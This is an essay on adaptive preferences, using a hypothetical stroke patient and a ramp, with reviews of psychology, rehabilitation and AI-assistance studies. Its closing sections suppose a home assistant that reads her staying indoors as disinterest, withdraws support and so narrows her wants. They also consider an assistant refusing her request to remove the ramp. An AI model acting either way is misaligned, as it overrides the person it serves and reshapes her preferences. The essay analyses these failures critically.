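An older set of experiments seems to show preferences changing after a single choice. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate some items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate them again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one. Psychologists usually attributed this to people reducing cognitive dissonance, which Elster thought might also explain sour grapes. If they were right, Ruth could have come to like the garden a little less each morning she chose the radio.

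Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the choice also reveals something about preferences that the first rating missed. Suppose a woman rates two prints 6 out of 10, but her real liking for each is equally likely to be 5, 6 or 7. She picks the one she really likes more, or tosses a coin if she likes them equally. Of the nine combinations, the print she picks is worth 7 in five, 6 in three and 5 in one, averaging 6.44. The print she rejects averages 5.56. If her second ratings match her real liking on average, the chosen print will seem to have gained 0.44 and the rejected print to have lost 0.44, although her liking for both has stayed the same.

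Researchers can correct for this by asking a second group to give both ratings before they choose. Any gap that opens up in that group can't be an effect of choosing. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, argue that Chen and Risen's general proof is mathematically incorrect, though a more limited version holds. They also point out that the gap appears in "blind choice" experiments, where people choose without knowing which item they are getting, so the choice can't reveal what they like. The most reasonable reading of the dispute seems to be the one in the title of a 2014 paper, *Choice both affects and reflects preferences*. Choosing probably changes liking somewhat, but Brehm's design can't show by how much.

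These experiments are about how a want might fade, and they don't show one returning. They also concern free choices between similar things, whereas Ruth may have had no choice about staying in. Chen and Risen's objection is still useful for studying ramps. Suppose fifty people get ramps, and those who use them go on to rate their gardens higher than those who don't. Going out may have revived their interest, or they may have been more interested to begin with.

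### Patients who expect to get better

Some surgical patients lose a normal bodily function and know that they may get it back. In a colostomy, a surgeon brings the large intestine out through an opening in the abdomen, and waste collects in a bag. An ileostomy does the same with the small intestine. A surgeon can sometimes reverse either operation later, depending mostly on the patient's anatomy.

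In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 71 such patients from a Michigan hospital, 41 of whom had reversible operations and 30 permanent ones. The patients answered questions about their satisfaction with life one week, one month and six months after leaving hospital, and placed themselves on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best.

| Measure | Reversible, one week | Reversible, six months | Permanent, one week | Permanent, six months |
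|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.44 | 3.95 | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Position on the ladder (0 to 10) | 5.80 | 5.29 | 5.57 | 6.89 |

Patients with no prospect of reversal became more satisfied than they had been, while those who could hope for one did not, even though the two groups had similar trouble with symptoms. Satisfaction fell in the reversible group, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Smith and colleagues suggest that people may put off the pain of accepting a loss while they still have a chance of avoiding it. Hoping for something better may also keep their attention on what is wrong now.

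This result is based on only 33 patients who gave scores at both one week and six months, 14 of whom had reversible operations. Another 13 had already had the reversal by six months, and Smith and colleagues left out their later scores. The reversible group's six-month average therefore covers only people who were still waiting, some of them possibly because something had gone wrong. The permanent group also included more people with cancer, though the researchers adjusted for this.

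The patients reported how satisfied they were, not what they wanted. A man with a permanent colostomy could be content and still accept a normal bowel at once if a surgeon offered him one. The change in the permanent group was in how well people lived with their situation, which seems to depend on what they believe about the future. If Ruth is content on day 100, it may be because she thinks the steps are permanent. Telling her that a ramp might arrive in the spring could make her less content, at least for a while. Elster would say this is no reason not to tell her, and Smith and colleagues likewise don't think doctors should recommend permanent operations when temporary ones are possible.

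Patients often describe the effect of hope differently. In interviews reported in *Experiences and coping with the altered body image in digestive stoma patients*, people with temporary openings said that knowing the opening would be closed helped them to cope. One said that a permanent opening would certainly have been harder to bear, but this patient had never had one and may have guessed wrong. Hope may also be a comfort in the first weeks and a burden later. In the Michigan study, the patients with reversible operations were slightly more satisfied at the start, though this difference could have been chance.

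### How people value a colostomy once it is gone

Another survey included people who had regained the lost function. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies*, wrote to 195 patients, 100 of whom had since had their colostomies reversed, and also questioned 567 members of the public. They used the time trade-off method, which asks how many years of life a person would give up to spend the rest in good health. Jeong and Cairns (2016), in *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation*, give the average values as 0.84 for people who currently had a colostomy, 0.64 for people who used to have one and 0.63 for the public. On average, current patients would therefore give up about 1.6 years out of ten to live without a colostomy, while former patients would give up about 3.6.

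The former patients had lived with a colostomy, yet they valued that life about as much as people who had never had one. Smith and colleagues suspect that the former patients remembered it as worse than it was, perhaps because they reasoned that it must have been bad.

But the result is also what Elster would predict. People may have come to care less about normal bowel function while they had the colostomy, then started to care again when they got it back. Or the patients who minded most may have been the keenest to have the reversal. The survey can't show which of these explanations is right, because it compared different people at one time. To show a want returning, the researchers would have had to question the same patients before and after the reversal.

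If Ruth starts gardening again and says her months indoors were dreadful, her memory may have been altered in the same way. This is another reason not to treat later gladness as proof.

### When people do not adapt

People often get used to things only in part, though much of the argument about adaptation assumes that they do adapt. The psychologist Richard Lucas (2007) used long-running national surveys in Germany and Britain to follow people from before they became disabled until years afterwards. On average, their life satisfaction fell when the disability began and recovered only a little. In two studies by Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012), people with new disabilities expected to improve considerably in all three areas they were asked about, but later reported little improvement.

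These averages are consistent with Barnes's claim that many disabled people value their lives as they are. An average fall in well-being also doesn't show how much of the unhappiness comes from the impairment and how much from steps, lost work or lack of money. Both sets of findings concern well-being, so they can't show whether any particular want faded or came back. But they do make it unsafe to assume that Ruth has come to terms with the steps because 100 days have passed. She may still mind them but have stopped mentioning it.

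### Arms that can move but don't

The best evidence about restored options comes from people who, like Ruth, have had a stroke. Many of them use their weaker arm less than they could, which is called learned non-use when it arises because early attempts failed. *Animal models of post-ischemic forced use rehabilitation* describes how it develops. Soon after the stroke, attempts to use the limb fail or have unpleasant consequences, so the patient stops trying and uses the other one. The limb may later recover enough to be useful, but by then she has stopped using it. This closely resembles the calculation in which Ruth fails nine times on the steps and never finds out that her leg has improved.

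*Virtuous and Vicious Cycles of Arm Use and Function Post-stroke* measures non-use as the difference between what a patient can do when told to use the arm and what she does when free to choose. Non-use may cause further loss of function.

Constraint-induced movement therapy is meant to reverse this. The patient wears a mitt or sling on the better arm for most of the day and practises intensively with the weaker one. *The functional significance of cortical reorganization* traces the treatment to experiments on monkeys that had no feeling in one arm because surgeons had cut its sensory nerves. The monkeys could regain movement long after the injury, so the first human trials recruited patients who had had strokes long before. At the time, researchers had no evidence that any treatment could improve an arm more than a year after a stroke, so a large improvement within two weeks was unlikely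 to be natural recovery.

The largest early trial, EXCITE, enrolled patients three to nine months after a first stroke. Wolf, Winstein and colleagues (2006) reported it in *Effect of Constraint-Induced Movement Therapy on Upper Extremity Function*. They screened 3,626 people at seven American centres and randomly assigned 222 to the therapy or to usual care, which for some meant no treatment. For two weeks, patients in the therapy group aimed to wear the mitt for 90 per cent of their waking hours and trained for up to six hours each weekday. They signed a contract about wearing the mitt, and a sensor in it recorded whether they did.

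| Measure | Therapy, at the start | Therapy, after a year | Usual care, at the start | Usual care, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time for a test task | 19.3 seconds | 9.3 seconds | 24.0 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Use of the weak arm in daily life (0 to 5) | 1.21 | 2.13 | 1.15 | 1.65 |
| Daily activities in which patients used the arm at least half as much as before the stroke | 18% | 42% | 18% | 31% |

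Both groups improved, but the therapy group improved more. The patients gave the daily-life scores themselves and may have wanted to please the researchers, but carers who rated them separately reported a similar pattern. About a quarter of the patients had dropped out by the end of the year. The usual-care group had much less training, so Wolf and colleagues can't rule out that any therapy of the same intensity would have worked as well.

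Patients who started therapy late still seemed able to recover. Wolf and colleagues offered the therapy to the usual-care group after a year, and *Correlation of Motor-Task Related Brain Activation Changes With Motor Performance Changes*, a 2026 account of part of the same project, reports that earlier treatment had a larger effect but outcomes became equal in the long term. In *A Placebo-Controlled Trial of Constraint-Induced Movement Therapy for Upper Extremity After Stroke*, Taub, Uswatte and colleagues (2006) treated patients who were on average four and a half years past their strokes. Wolf and colleagues conclude from research on such patients that attention from therapists and the expectation of improvement don't explain the gains.

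So people can take up an option again after months or years of not using it. But they were recovering a skill, and perhaps confidence in it, and no one in the trial needed to start wanting anything again. A man who lifts his cup with his right hand because his left is weak wants his tea as much as ever. He also still gets his tea, which may help keep the want alive, whereas Ruth has no other way to reach her beans.

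### Why ability and opportunity may not be enough

*Principles of Neurorehabilitation After Stroke Based on Motor Learning and Brain Plasticity* reports that improvements in function from standard therapy often fail to carry over into daily life. It also reports a meta-analysis that found no overall benefit from restraining the better arm without the rest of the treatment. Taking away the alternative was apparently not enough to bring the weaker arm back into use. Similarly, we should not expect Ruth to go into the garden just because her radio is taken away.

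Confidence seems to make a difference. *Predicting Arm Nonuse in Individuals with Good Arm Motor Function after Stroke* looked back at 78 patients to see what predicted low use of an arm that worked fairly well after rehabilitation. One of the five best predictors was patients' belief in their own abilities, as measured by a questionnaire before treatment. The other four measured how well or how much they used the arm. This is a correlation, and people may doubt themselves for good reason, but it is what one would expect if some patients could use the arm but didn't believe they could.

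*Use It and Improve It or Lose It* combines the two influences in a mathematical model. Using the arm improves it, and a better arm is more attractive to use. Losing confidence, for example after spilling hot coffee on someone, makes patients use it less. In the simulations, if treatment raised function and confidence far enough, patients then used the arm enough for it to keep improving without further help. If the model is right, patients whose treatment stops too early may lose their gains. In the earlier calculation, one successful trip down the steps was enough to restart Ruth's attempts, but it might not be enough in a model like this one.

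A patient may also have the ability, the opportunity and a reason to use her weak arm, and still use the other from habit. Sporn, Bonyadi and colleagues (2025), in *Use of the non-paretic arm reflects a habitual behaviour in chronic stroke*, tested this with 30 people at least six months after a stroke. The participants sat in a robotic frame that supported both arms, with a small target just in front of each hand. They could reach each target only with the arm on that side. One target was often worth 20 points and the other 10, and their task was to score as many points as they could.

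When the weaker arm would earn more and participants had unlimited time, they used the better arm on only about 2 per cent of trials. When they had to hurry, this rose to about 22 per cent. Hurrying made no such difference when the better arm earned more, so they weren't simply choosing at random. The better arm wasn't significantly faster either. Some participants told the researchers they knew they favoured the better arm "when life gets busy".

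The movements were only two centimetres long, and the participants were already in a specialist rehabilitation programme, so other patients might do worse even without a time limit. But the experiment adds habit to the four explanations for Ruth's 100 days. She might want to go out and trust the ramp, but settle down with the radio before she thinks of the garden. Sporn and colleagues suggest plans that tie an action to a cue, such as "If I reach for a cup, I will use my paretic arm". Ruth could plan to open the back door when she finishes breakfast. If that were enough to get her outside, it would be a mistake to say that her interest had returned.

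### New homes and new examples

People can also change their minds about a new option after they see what it is like. Pennhurst was a large institution in Pennsylvania for people with intellectual disabilities. After a court ruled in the 1970s that residents should move into the community, James Conroy, Valerie Bradley and their colleagues followed people who left and surveyed their families. Many families opposed the move beforehand, but most supported it afterwards.

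The simplest explanation is that the relatives had feared the new homes would be unsafe or wouldn't last, and changed their minds when they saw them. Some may instead have accepted the move because they couldn't prevent it, which would itself be adaptation. In either case, these are the relatives' views, so the change in them can't show whether the residents had lost a wish to live elsewhere and regained it.

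People's beliefs can change even when they gain no new options. In rural Ethiopia, Tanguy Bernard and colleagues invited randomly chosen villagers to watch short documentaries about people from similar backgrounds who had improved their lives through their own efforts. Others watched ordinary entertainment, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the stories from the effect of going to see a film. Six months later, those who had seen the documentaries had somewhat higher aspirations and had put more into savings and their children's schooling.

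The villagers saw documentaries but received no money or new schools. The documentaries may have convinced them that effort brings results, which would be a change in belief, or made them want more for their children. Higher aspirations are consistent with either explanation, because people tend to aim for what they think they can get. Nussbaum reported something similar about the women in Gujarat who watched videos of women like themselves, but the experiment in Ethiopia had a comparison group. For Ruth, the nearest equivalent would be meeting someone her own age who gardens with a weak leg.

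### People who could go back and don't

Some people decline an option when they get it back. In the stoma interviews, some patients who could have had a reversal preferred to stay as they were. One said that life was as good as it had been before, and that the opening had "already become part of me". If we take this at face value, the patient was content and no longer wanted a normal bowel, even when offered the chance to have one.

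This case only partly supports a defender of adapted wants, though. The surgeon couldn't guarantee the result, and the patient gave that as a reason for refusing, so the patient was turning down a risky operation rather than a healthy bowel. A ramp carries much less risk than surgery, so Ruth's refusal of one would be better evidence that she didn't want to go out. The interviews also can't show how common such refusals are. They do show that someone can remain content with what she has after being offered a change, which will puzzle a researcher who expects every want to return.

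### A study that could tell the explanations apart

None of these researchers set out to answer the question about Ruth, but their designs suggest how a study could. It would have to start in hospital, before people with steps at home had been shut out of their gardens for long. Otherwise, nobody could later tell those who had lost interest from those who never had any. The researchers would ask each person what she used to do outdoors and how much she hoped to do it again.

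On day 100, they would offer an actual outing to each person who had not been out. Two helpers would take her into her own garden for an hour, by a route that required no effort and that she had seen was safe. The offer has to be real because, if asked a hypothetical question, she might answer one about the steps instead. A real offer is also needed to settle the dispute with Baber, who counts a person as preferring whatever she would choose when informed. If Ruth turned down an easy, safe hour outside on day 100 and accepted the same offer six months later, her preference would have changed even by Baber's definition.

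The researchers would also ask how likely she thought she was to manage the steps, and a physiotherapist would test whether she could. A successful test might itself restore her confidence, so some randomly chosen participants should skip it.

Researchers would then randomly assign people to five groups. The first would get nothing new for the time being. The second would get a ramp, and the third would get a ramp and see a neighbour use it. The fourth would practise on the steps with a therapist, and the fifth would get a ramp and a daily reminder that it was there. After six months, everyone would receive the same offer of an outing, and anyone who still lacked a ramp could have one.

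| Why she had not been out | Answer to the offer on day 100 | What should get her out | Answer to the offer after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| She couldn't manage the steps | Yes | A ramp | Yes |
| She thought she would fail | Yes | Seeing the ramp work, or a successful attempt at the steps | Yes |
| She had lost the skill but could relearn it | Yes | Practice, or a ramp | Yes |
| She was used to staying in | Yes | A ramp and a reminder | Yes |
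| She had lost interest, and it can return | No | A ramp and time | Yes |
| She had lost interest for good, or never had any | No | Nothing | No |

Only the fifth row shows a want returning. The last row covers two kinds of people, whom the researchers could tell apart by what each had said in hospital. Real people would not fit the table so neatly. Someone might say no on day 100 because it was raining or she disliked the helpers, so the researchers should make the offer on several days.

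They would also have to compare whole groups, including everyone who never used her ramp, because comparing only those who went out with those who stayed in would run into Chen and Risen's problem. If just as many people in the group with nothing new changed their answer from no to yes, then time, better health or a second invitation would explain the change, rather than the ramp.

The groups would have to be large. In the earlier example, 28 women never went out, and nine of them had lost an interest they once had. If a ramp brought it back for three of the nine, the researchers would see three changed answers among 28 women with ramps and perhaps none among 28 without. But if three of those 56 women were going to change their answers anyway, random assignment would put all three in the ramp group about 12 per cent of the time. A study would need several hundred people to detect an effect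 of that size reliably, and it would have to follow them for longer than the week or month that a family might try a ramp before putting it away.

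## Whether an assistant would entrench restrictions, and what would prevent it

If a family puts the ramp away too soon, someone may notice Ruth looking out at the beans and bring the ramp back. An assistant that relies on its record of her trips is less likely to discover the mistake, because Ruth can't make a trip for it to record while the ramp is in the cupboard.

The mistake could then grow. Ruth stays in, and the assistant takes this for lack of interest. It puts the ramp away, stops mentioning the garden and starts stacking the recycling by the back door. To go out, Ruth would now have to ask for the ramp, wait while the assistant moved the recycling, and explain why she had changed her mind. She doesn't bother, so her leg gets no practice, and the assistant counts each day indoors as further evidence that she isn't interested.

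So far the assistant is simply wrong. But if Ruth's wish to go out fades while she can't, it will eventually be right.

### How a wrong guess comes true

Suppose 5 per cent of the women who still want the garden lose interest each month it is closed to them. After n months, the share who still want it is 0.95ⁿ, which is 54 per cent after a year and 29 per cent after two.

In the earlier example, 28 of 100 women had not been out in 100 days, and 18 of them wanted to go out. An assistant that assumed they were able to go out would have concluded that almost none of the 28 wanted to. If it kept all 28 ramps in the cupboard, about ten of the 18 would still want to go out to the garden a year later, and about five after two years. If someone checked the assistant's conclusion by asking the women what they wanted, it would be right about 10 of the 28 at the start and about 23 two years later, though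 the assistant had learned nothing in between. To detect the problem, a developer would have to ask the women before the ramps were put away, or compare them with women whose ramps had stayed down.

The result depends heavily on the rate of 5 per cent, which is invented. The studies of restored options don't supply a real one.

| Share who lose interest each month | Still want the garden after one year | Still want it after two years |
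|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% | 29% |
| 10% | 28% | 8% |

A woman who could manage the steps but is sure she would fall may lose the ability to go as well as the wish. If such women have a 5 per cent chance each month of losing each one, independently of the other, only 29 per cent would still have both after one year, and 9 per cent after two.

### Carers who reward dependence

The closest studies of such a loop are about human carers. For *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care* (1980), Barton, Baltes and Orzech recorded 1,428 actions by 36 residents and 17 staff over 23 days. Residents mostly did things for themselves, while staff mostly supported dependence, for example by taking over a task. Staff were more likely to support dependence than independence even when a resident had just done something independently.

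Baltes, Burgess and Stewart (1980), in *Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents*, watched six staff and the 48 residents in their care for an hour on each of 11 mornings. Staff usually didn't respond when residents did something for themselves, but almost always supported dependent behavior. A resident who wanted company could learn from this that she would get two minutes of conversation if she held out her arm for help with a sleeve, but none if she struggled with it herself.

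In *On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, researchers observed 40 residents during three 14-day periods, three months apart. They again found steady support for dependent self-care and no consistent response to independent self-care. But the residents' behavior changed little across the three periods, and long-standing residents behaved much like newer ones. If the carers were making people steadily more dependent, one would expect some decline over time. The change may have happened soon after people moved in, or something may have protected them. Barton and colleagues suggest that residents may have had their own reasons to keep doing things for themselves, or encouragement from people other than staff.

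The psychologists Margret Baltes and Hans-Werner Wahl called the two patterns the dependence-support script and the independence-ignore script. According to *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, their research provides strong evidence that carers who wrongly assume a person needs help can create that need. The scripts also appeared outside institutions, in private homes and among relatives. When researchers got carers to change how they responded, older people did significantly more for themselves, which is better evidence of cause and effect than the observations.

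Carers still take over in this way. *The Support of Autonomy for Nursing Home Residents with Dementia* (Hoek, Verbeek and colleagues, 2019) reports 1,815 observations of morning care for 55 residents in eight Dutch nursing-home wards. Staff took over tasks whether or not a resident could make the choice herself.

These researchers counted residents' actions but didn't measure what they wanted. *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants* quotes a nursing assistant in China who came closer to describing a loss of desire, saying that if you always leave older people in bed, "they become less and less willing to move". This is one carer's impression, and weakness or pain could also make people unwilling to move.

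The carers in these studies did too much, while Ruth's assistant does too little about the garden. The assistant could make both mistakes, bringing Ruth's tea and post as soon as she looks round for them but doing nothing when she stands at the back door.

### A plant to look after

In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested what happens when nursing-home residents have more control. One group heard a talk about their responsibility for themselves, could make more choices, and had plants to look after. The other group heard a talk about the staff's responsibility for them, and staff watered their plants. The first group became more alert and active than the second and reported greater well-being.

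The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the researchers chose two similar floors of a home in Connecticut and randomly assigned a different talk to each. With only one floor in each group, a kinder nurse or a sunnier lounge could explain the difference. The database also lists 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51 per cent.

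Eighteen months later, nurses' ratings and figures on health and deaths still favoured the residents with more responsibility. The finding about deaths attracted the most attention, but Rodin and Langer later published a correction. They had miscalculated its statistical significance, which fell short of the usual standard.

The experiment supports giving Ruth more say over her days, but it can't show which part of the treatment mattered or whether anyone regained a desire that had faded.

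### Giving up after help from a machine

Engineers who build rehabilitation robots worry about "slacking", in which a patient puts in less effort because the robot is moving the limb. Many therefore program the robot to help only as much as the patient needs.

Help from AI with mental tasks can have a similar effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people. Some practised fractions or reading questions with a chatbot, and the rest without one. The researchers then removed the chatbot and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip a problem and were not penalised for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

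| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The top row is the least reliable. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could pass this check by copying the chatbot's answers. When they repeated the experiment, they tested everyone beforehand, and the difference in skipping shrank to a size that chance could explain.

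How people used the chatbot may matter more than whether they had one. In the repeat, 61 per cent of those with a chatbot said they had mainly asked it for answers. This group later skipped 13 per cent of the problems, compared with 5 per cent for those who had asked for hints or explanations. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the less determined ones may have asked for answers, although all the groups had performed similarly beforehand.

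Liu and colleagues suggest that unaided work feels slower to people who have become used to instant answers, and that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do. Ruth doesn't know what she can do either, since her estimate of 1 in 11 can change only if she tries the steps. But each of their experiments lasted about fifteen minutes and the test followed immediately, so the effect could have worn off by that evening.

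Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports on a study in which chess students learned less when they could get AI help on demand. The difference remained weeks after training ended. The students understood that relying on the help would hold them back, but they still asked for it in difficult positions.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles in three phases. In the middle phase, some could pay to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged. The researchers measured skill as the number of objects a person placed correctly per minute. Between the first and last phases, skill rose by 1.95 among people with no AI, 1.66 among those with expensive help and 1.32 among those with cheap help. The difference between cheap help and none was statistically weak, and all groups were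 about equally accurate in the last phase. Cheap help may have slowed people's learning, but it didn't make them worse than when they started.

Wu and colleagues also found that people performed better while using AI than they later did alone. An assistant that judged Ruth's ability from trips on which it had held her arm could therefore expect too much of her once it let go. If she then stayed in, it might attribute this to lack of interest.

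### Options that drop out of view

Recommendation systems already carry out part of the loop, because they decide what to show people based on their past choices. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite research in which such systems narrowed what users saw and chose without making them more satisfied. *Recognising the importance of preference change* warns of a runaway version, in which a system steers people's behaviour, the behaviour changes their preferences, and the system learns from the changed behaviour. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it has helped to narrow.

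People may watch a narrower range of films because they don't think of the ones that disappeared from the screen, so narrower viewing doesn't show that they stopped wanting them. A film that a service no longer recommends is also usually still in its catalogue, where a viewer can search for it, whereas Ruth can't get the ramp out of the cupboard by herself.

Many recommenders also use collaborative filtering, which assumes that a person's preferences resemble those of people with a similar background or similar behaviour. This could spread mistakes from some houses to others. Suppose a company sets each new assistant's starting estimate from the households it already serves. In many of them the ramp is in a cupboard and nobody gardens, so the company lowers the starting chance that a stroke patient wants her garden from 90 to 50 per cent. After 100 days of non-use, even an assistant that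 allows for a 20 per cent chance of inability would put the chance that she wants it at 17 per cent, compared with 64 per cent before the change. With a starting figure of 35 per cent, the estimate would end just below 10 per cent.

None of these studies shows a deployed assistant causing the full loop. To show that, researchers would need to find an assistant that treated non-use as disinterest and withdrew its support, then establish that people who lost the support came to want the activity less than similar people who kept it. This last step, in which people's desire fades and the assistant's mistaken assumption becomes true, has the least evidence.

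### The cost of each mistake

An assistant has to do something with the ramp in the meantime. Suppose having it down costs Ruth 1 a month in clutter and annoyance, and is worth 10 a month if she is someone who would want the garden. If p is the chance that she would, the ramp should stay as long as

10p − 1 > 0

which means as long as p is above 10 per cent.

Suppose two assistants see Ruth leave the ramp unused for 30 days. One assumes she trusts it and puts p at 7 per cent. It expects to lose 0.3 a month by keeping the ramp down, so it puts the ramp away. The other allows for her probably not trusting it and puts p at 59 per cent. It expects to gain 4.9 a month by keeping the ramp down, so it leaves the ramp in place.

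But the gain of 4.9 depends on her using the ramp. Nearly all of the 59 per cent of women who want to go to the garden don't trust their ramps, so they get no benefit from having one. Suppose a demonstration by the neighbour causes 3 worth of trouble and embarrassment, and convinces half of the women who want to go. A ramp would then be worth about 3 a month on average across all the women who haven't used theirs. After subtracting 1 for the burden of the ramp itself, the benefit would make up for the demonstration within two months.

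The threshold also depends on the ramp. If seeing it every morning reminded Ruth of what she had lost, the harm to her might be 4 a month, and the assistant would need to be 40 per cent sure. If the ramp folded flat against the wall, the harm might be 0.5, which would lower the threshold to 5 per cent, and even the estimate of 7 per cent would justify keeping it. Finding a less annoying ramp may be easier than finding out what Ruth believes.

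The calculation uses her counterfactual want. An assistant that used her present want instead would eventually decide differently. Of the 28 women who never went out, 64 per cent wanted the garden at the start. If no ramp were available and 5 per cent of those still interested lost interest each month, the share would fall below 10 per cent after just over three years. Such an assistant would then decide that a ramp wasn't worth the clutter, even if it had allowed for inability from the beginning.

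Counting only present wants also makes the mistake look less serious. A woman who would want the garden loses 9 a month without a ramp, or 540 over five years. If the assistant stopped counting the loss whenever a woman lost interest, the average loss counted would be only about 172. Elster's complaint about utilitarians applies here too, because most of the apparent reduction comes from women no longer wanting what they can't have.

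### Rules for keeping the way open

Kanwal and Tran argue that designers should control both how well AI systems satisfy people's wants and how the systems change those wants over time. They propose several constraints, some of which would protect Ruth better than others.

One safeguard is for a system to preserve more of a person's future options when it is less certain about her preferences. This would keep the ramp available if the assistant's estimate were 59 per cent. But the assistant that concluded from 100 days of non-use that Ruth didn't want the garden was almost certain, so the safeguard would have little effect on it. A designer would first have to make the assistant allow for the possibility that she couldn't go there.

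They would also limit how far and how fast a system can shift a person's preferences from what they would have been under some baseline. In Ruth's case, the result depends on which baseline is chosen. If it is a house with the ramp in the cupboard, her gradual loss of interest doesn't count as the assistant's influence, but reviving her interest does. If it is a house with the ramp down, an assistant that puts the ramp away is responsible for the 46 per cent of women who lose interest within a year. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing a system with no intervention isn't enough where someone's preferences are already following a harmful course, as in addiction or discrimination. Someone would still have to decide whether three steps and a long winter indoors count as such a case.

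Another constraint is that the person would endorse what happened, given the preferences she has at the end. This is the weakest protection against the loop. After two years indoors, Ruth might say that the assistant was right to clear the hallway, and the assistant would then have met the constraint.

Kanwal and Tran also describe a stricter rule from Micah Carroll and colleagues, which allows a system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences being considered. Laying the ramp would break this rule because it makes things worse by Ruth's indoor preferences. Removing a ramp already in place would also break it, because that makes things worse by the preferences she would have if she used the garden. The rule would therefore stop the assistant from offering support as well as from withdrawing it. Kanwal and Tran object that such a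 rule would probably lead to doing nothing in many real situations.

Designers could interrupt the loop with simpler precautions. Once the ramp is in the cupboard, the assistant could stop treating Ruth's days indoors as evidence of what she wants, since she has no chance to show otherwise. It could also leave a ramp in place until she asks for it to be removed, instead of removing it automatically when it hasn't been used for a while.

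If it does ask her, the wording matters. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people express different preferences depending on how someone phrases the question. "You never use this, shall I put it away?" makes it easy for Ruth to agree. It would be fairer to mention both keeping it and putting it away, and to add that she can change her mind at any time.

### Telling her and trying it

A ramp that Ruth doesn't trust won't help her, so the assistant should tell her that it works. Kanwal and Tran would require a system not to worsen factual mistakes that affect people's preferences, and would allow it to correct them where the evidence is reliable. The permission matters more for Ruth, because an assistant that only avoided worsening her mistakes could leave her believing for years that the ramp wouldn't hold her. The assistant should also tell her that the ramp is slippery in the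 rain.

Information may not be enough, since the chess students knew what was good for them and still didn't do it. A supported trial would give Ruth direct experience of going out, and the experiments on AI help suggest how to run it. In the logic puzzles, people who spent more of their time working things out alone improved more. Once Wu and colleagues had accounted for that, how often people asked for help made no clear difference. If stroke patients are similar, Ruth could ask for an arm as often as she liked, provided she tried each part of the journey first. The assistant would walk beside her, ready to catch her, and turn back when she said so.

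A trial is also more informative if it comes early. Suppose the 18 women who wanted the garden have gone a year without a way to reach it, and eight of them have lost interest. Each woman then has a month with a ramp she trusts. Nearly all of the ten who still want the garden will use it. If interest returns as slowly as it faded, at 5 per cent a month, on average fewer than one of the other eight will have regained it by the end of the trial. The family would probably conclude that the rest had never cared about gardens.

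### When help becomes pestering

All of this could be very tiresome for a woman who is content indoors. *Unasked-for support and unsolicited advice* reports that people of all ages found unasked-for support more unpleasant than pleasant, mainly because it implied that they were incompetent. Older adults said they received less of it than younger ones did, but found it just as unpleasant. If the assistant asks Ruth every morning whether she'd like to try the ramp, she may take the question as a criticism of her judgement.

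Pressure could also make Ruth less willing to accept help she wants. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* links feeling autonomous with better physical and psychological well-being among residents, and feeling controlled with worse. Residents who felt controlled were also less inclined to choose to rely on staff. Unhappy people may be more likely to feel controlled, so the link doesn't prove that control caused the harm. But if people react to machines in the same way, and an assistant nags Ruth about the garden, she may not ask it for the ramp on the one day she'd like to go out.

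If each reminder is a burden of 0.1 to Ruth, daily reminders add up to 3 a month, three times the burden of the ramp. Together they come to 4, so to justify both, the assistant would need to be more than 40 per cent sure that she would want the garden. The case for leaving a ramp down is therefore much stronger than the case for daily reminders about it. One question in the spring would hardly bother her.

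A deeper objection to running Ruth's house by this arithmetic is that it can override her own decisions. Suppose she asks the assistant to take the ramp away, and it estimates an 11 per cent chance that she would come to want the garden. Under the formula, it should refuse her, even though she probably means what she says and the hallway is hers. Someone who gives weight to this objection can still use the calculation to decide what to suggest, or what to do when Ruth hasn't expressed a view, but the assistant should take the ramp away once she has decided.

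The assistant could accept her refusal without treating it as permanent or applying it to everything else. It could keep the ramp within easy reach, stop raising the subject, and record that she had declined this ramp, in this hallway, in November. It shouldn't conclude that she has no interest in plants and give up on the window box too. It might ask again if her leg improved or a neater ramp became available, unless she had told it not to.

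None of the philosophers discussed earlier wrote about home assistants, but their arguments suggest how they would judge each remedy.

| Position | Keep a ramp within reach | Tell her that it works | Offer a supported trial | Accept a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruckner | Yes, unless she objects | Yes | Yes, but without persisting | Yes, if she stands by it on reflection |
| Baber | Yes | Yes | Yes, as practical help and not as counselling | Yes |
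| Elster | Yes; her being content is no reason to remove it | Yes | Yes, without pressing her | Yes, but not as a justification for the restriction |
| Nussbaum | Yes, especially if it is her only way outdoors | Yes | Yes | Yes, as to whether she uses it |
| Khader | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of a conversation | Yes, once they have talked it over |

Telling Ruth the truth about the ramp is the least controversial remedy. These philosophers would be more likely to disagree if she wanted to get rid of the ramp, say by giving it to the neighbour. Bruckner's argument supports letting her do so today if she has thought about it. Khader would probably want a conversation first, and Nussbaum would worry about whether Ruth had another way to get outdoors.

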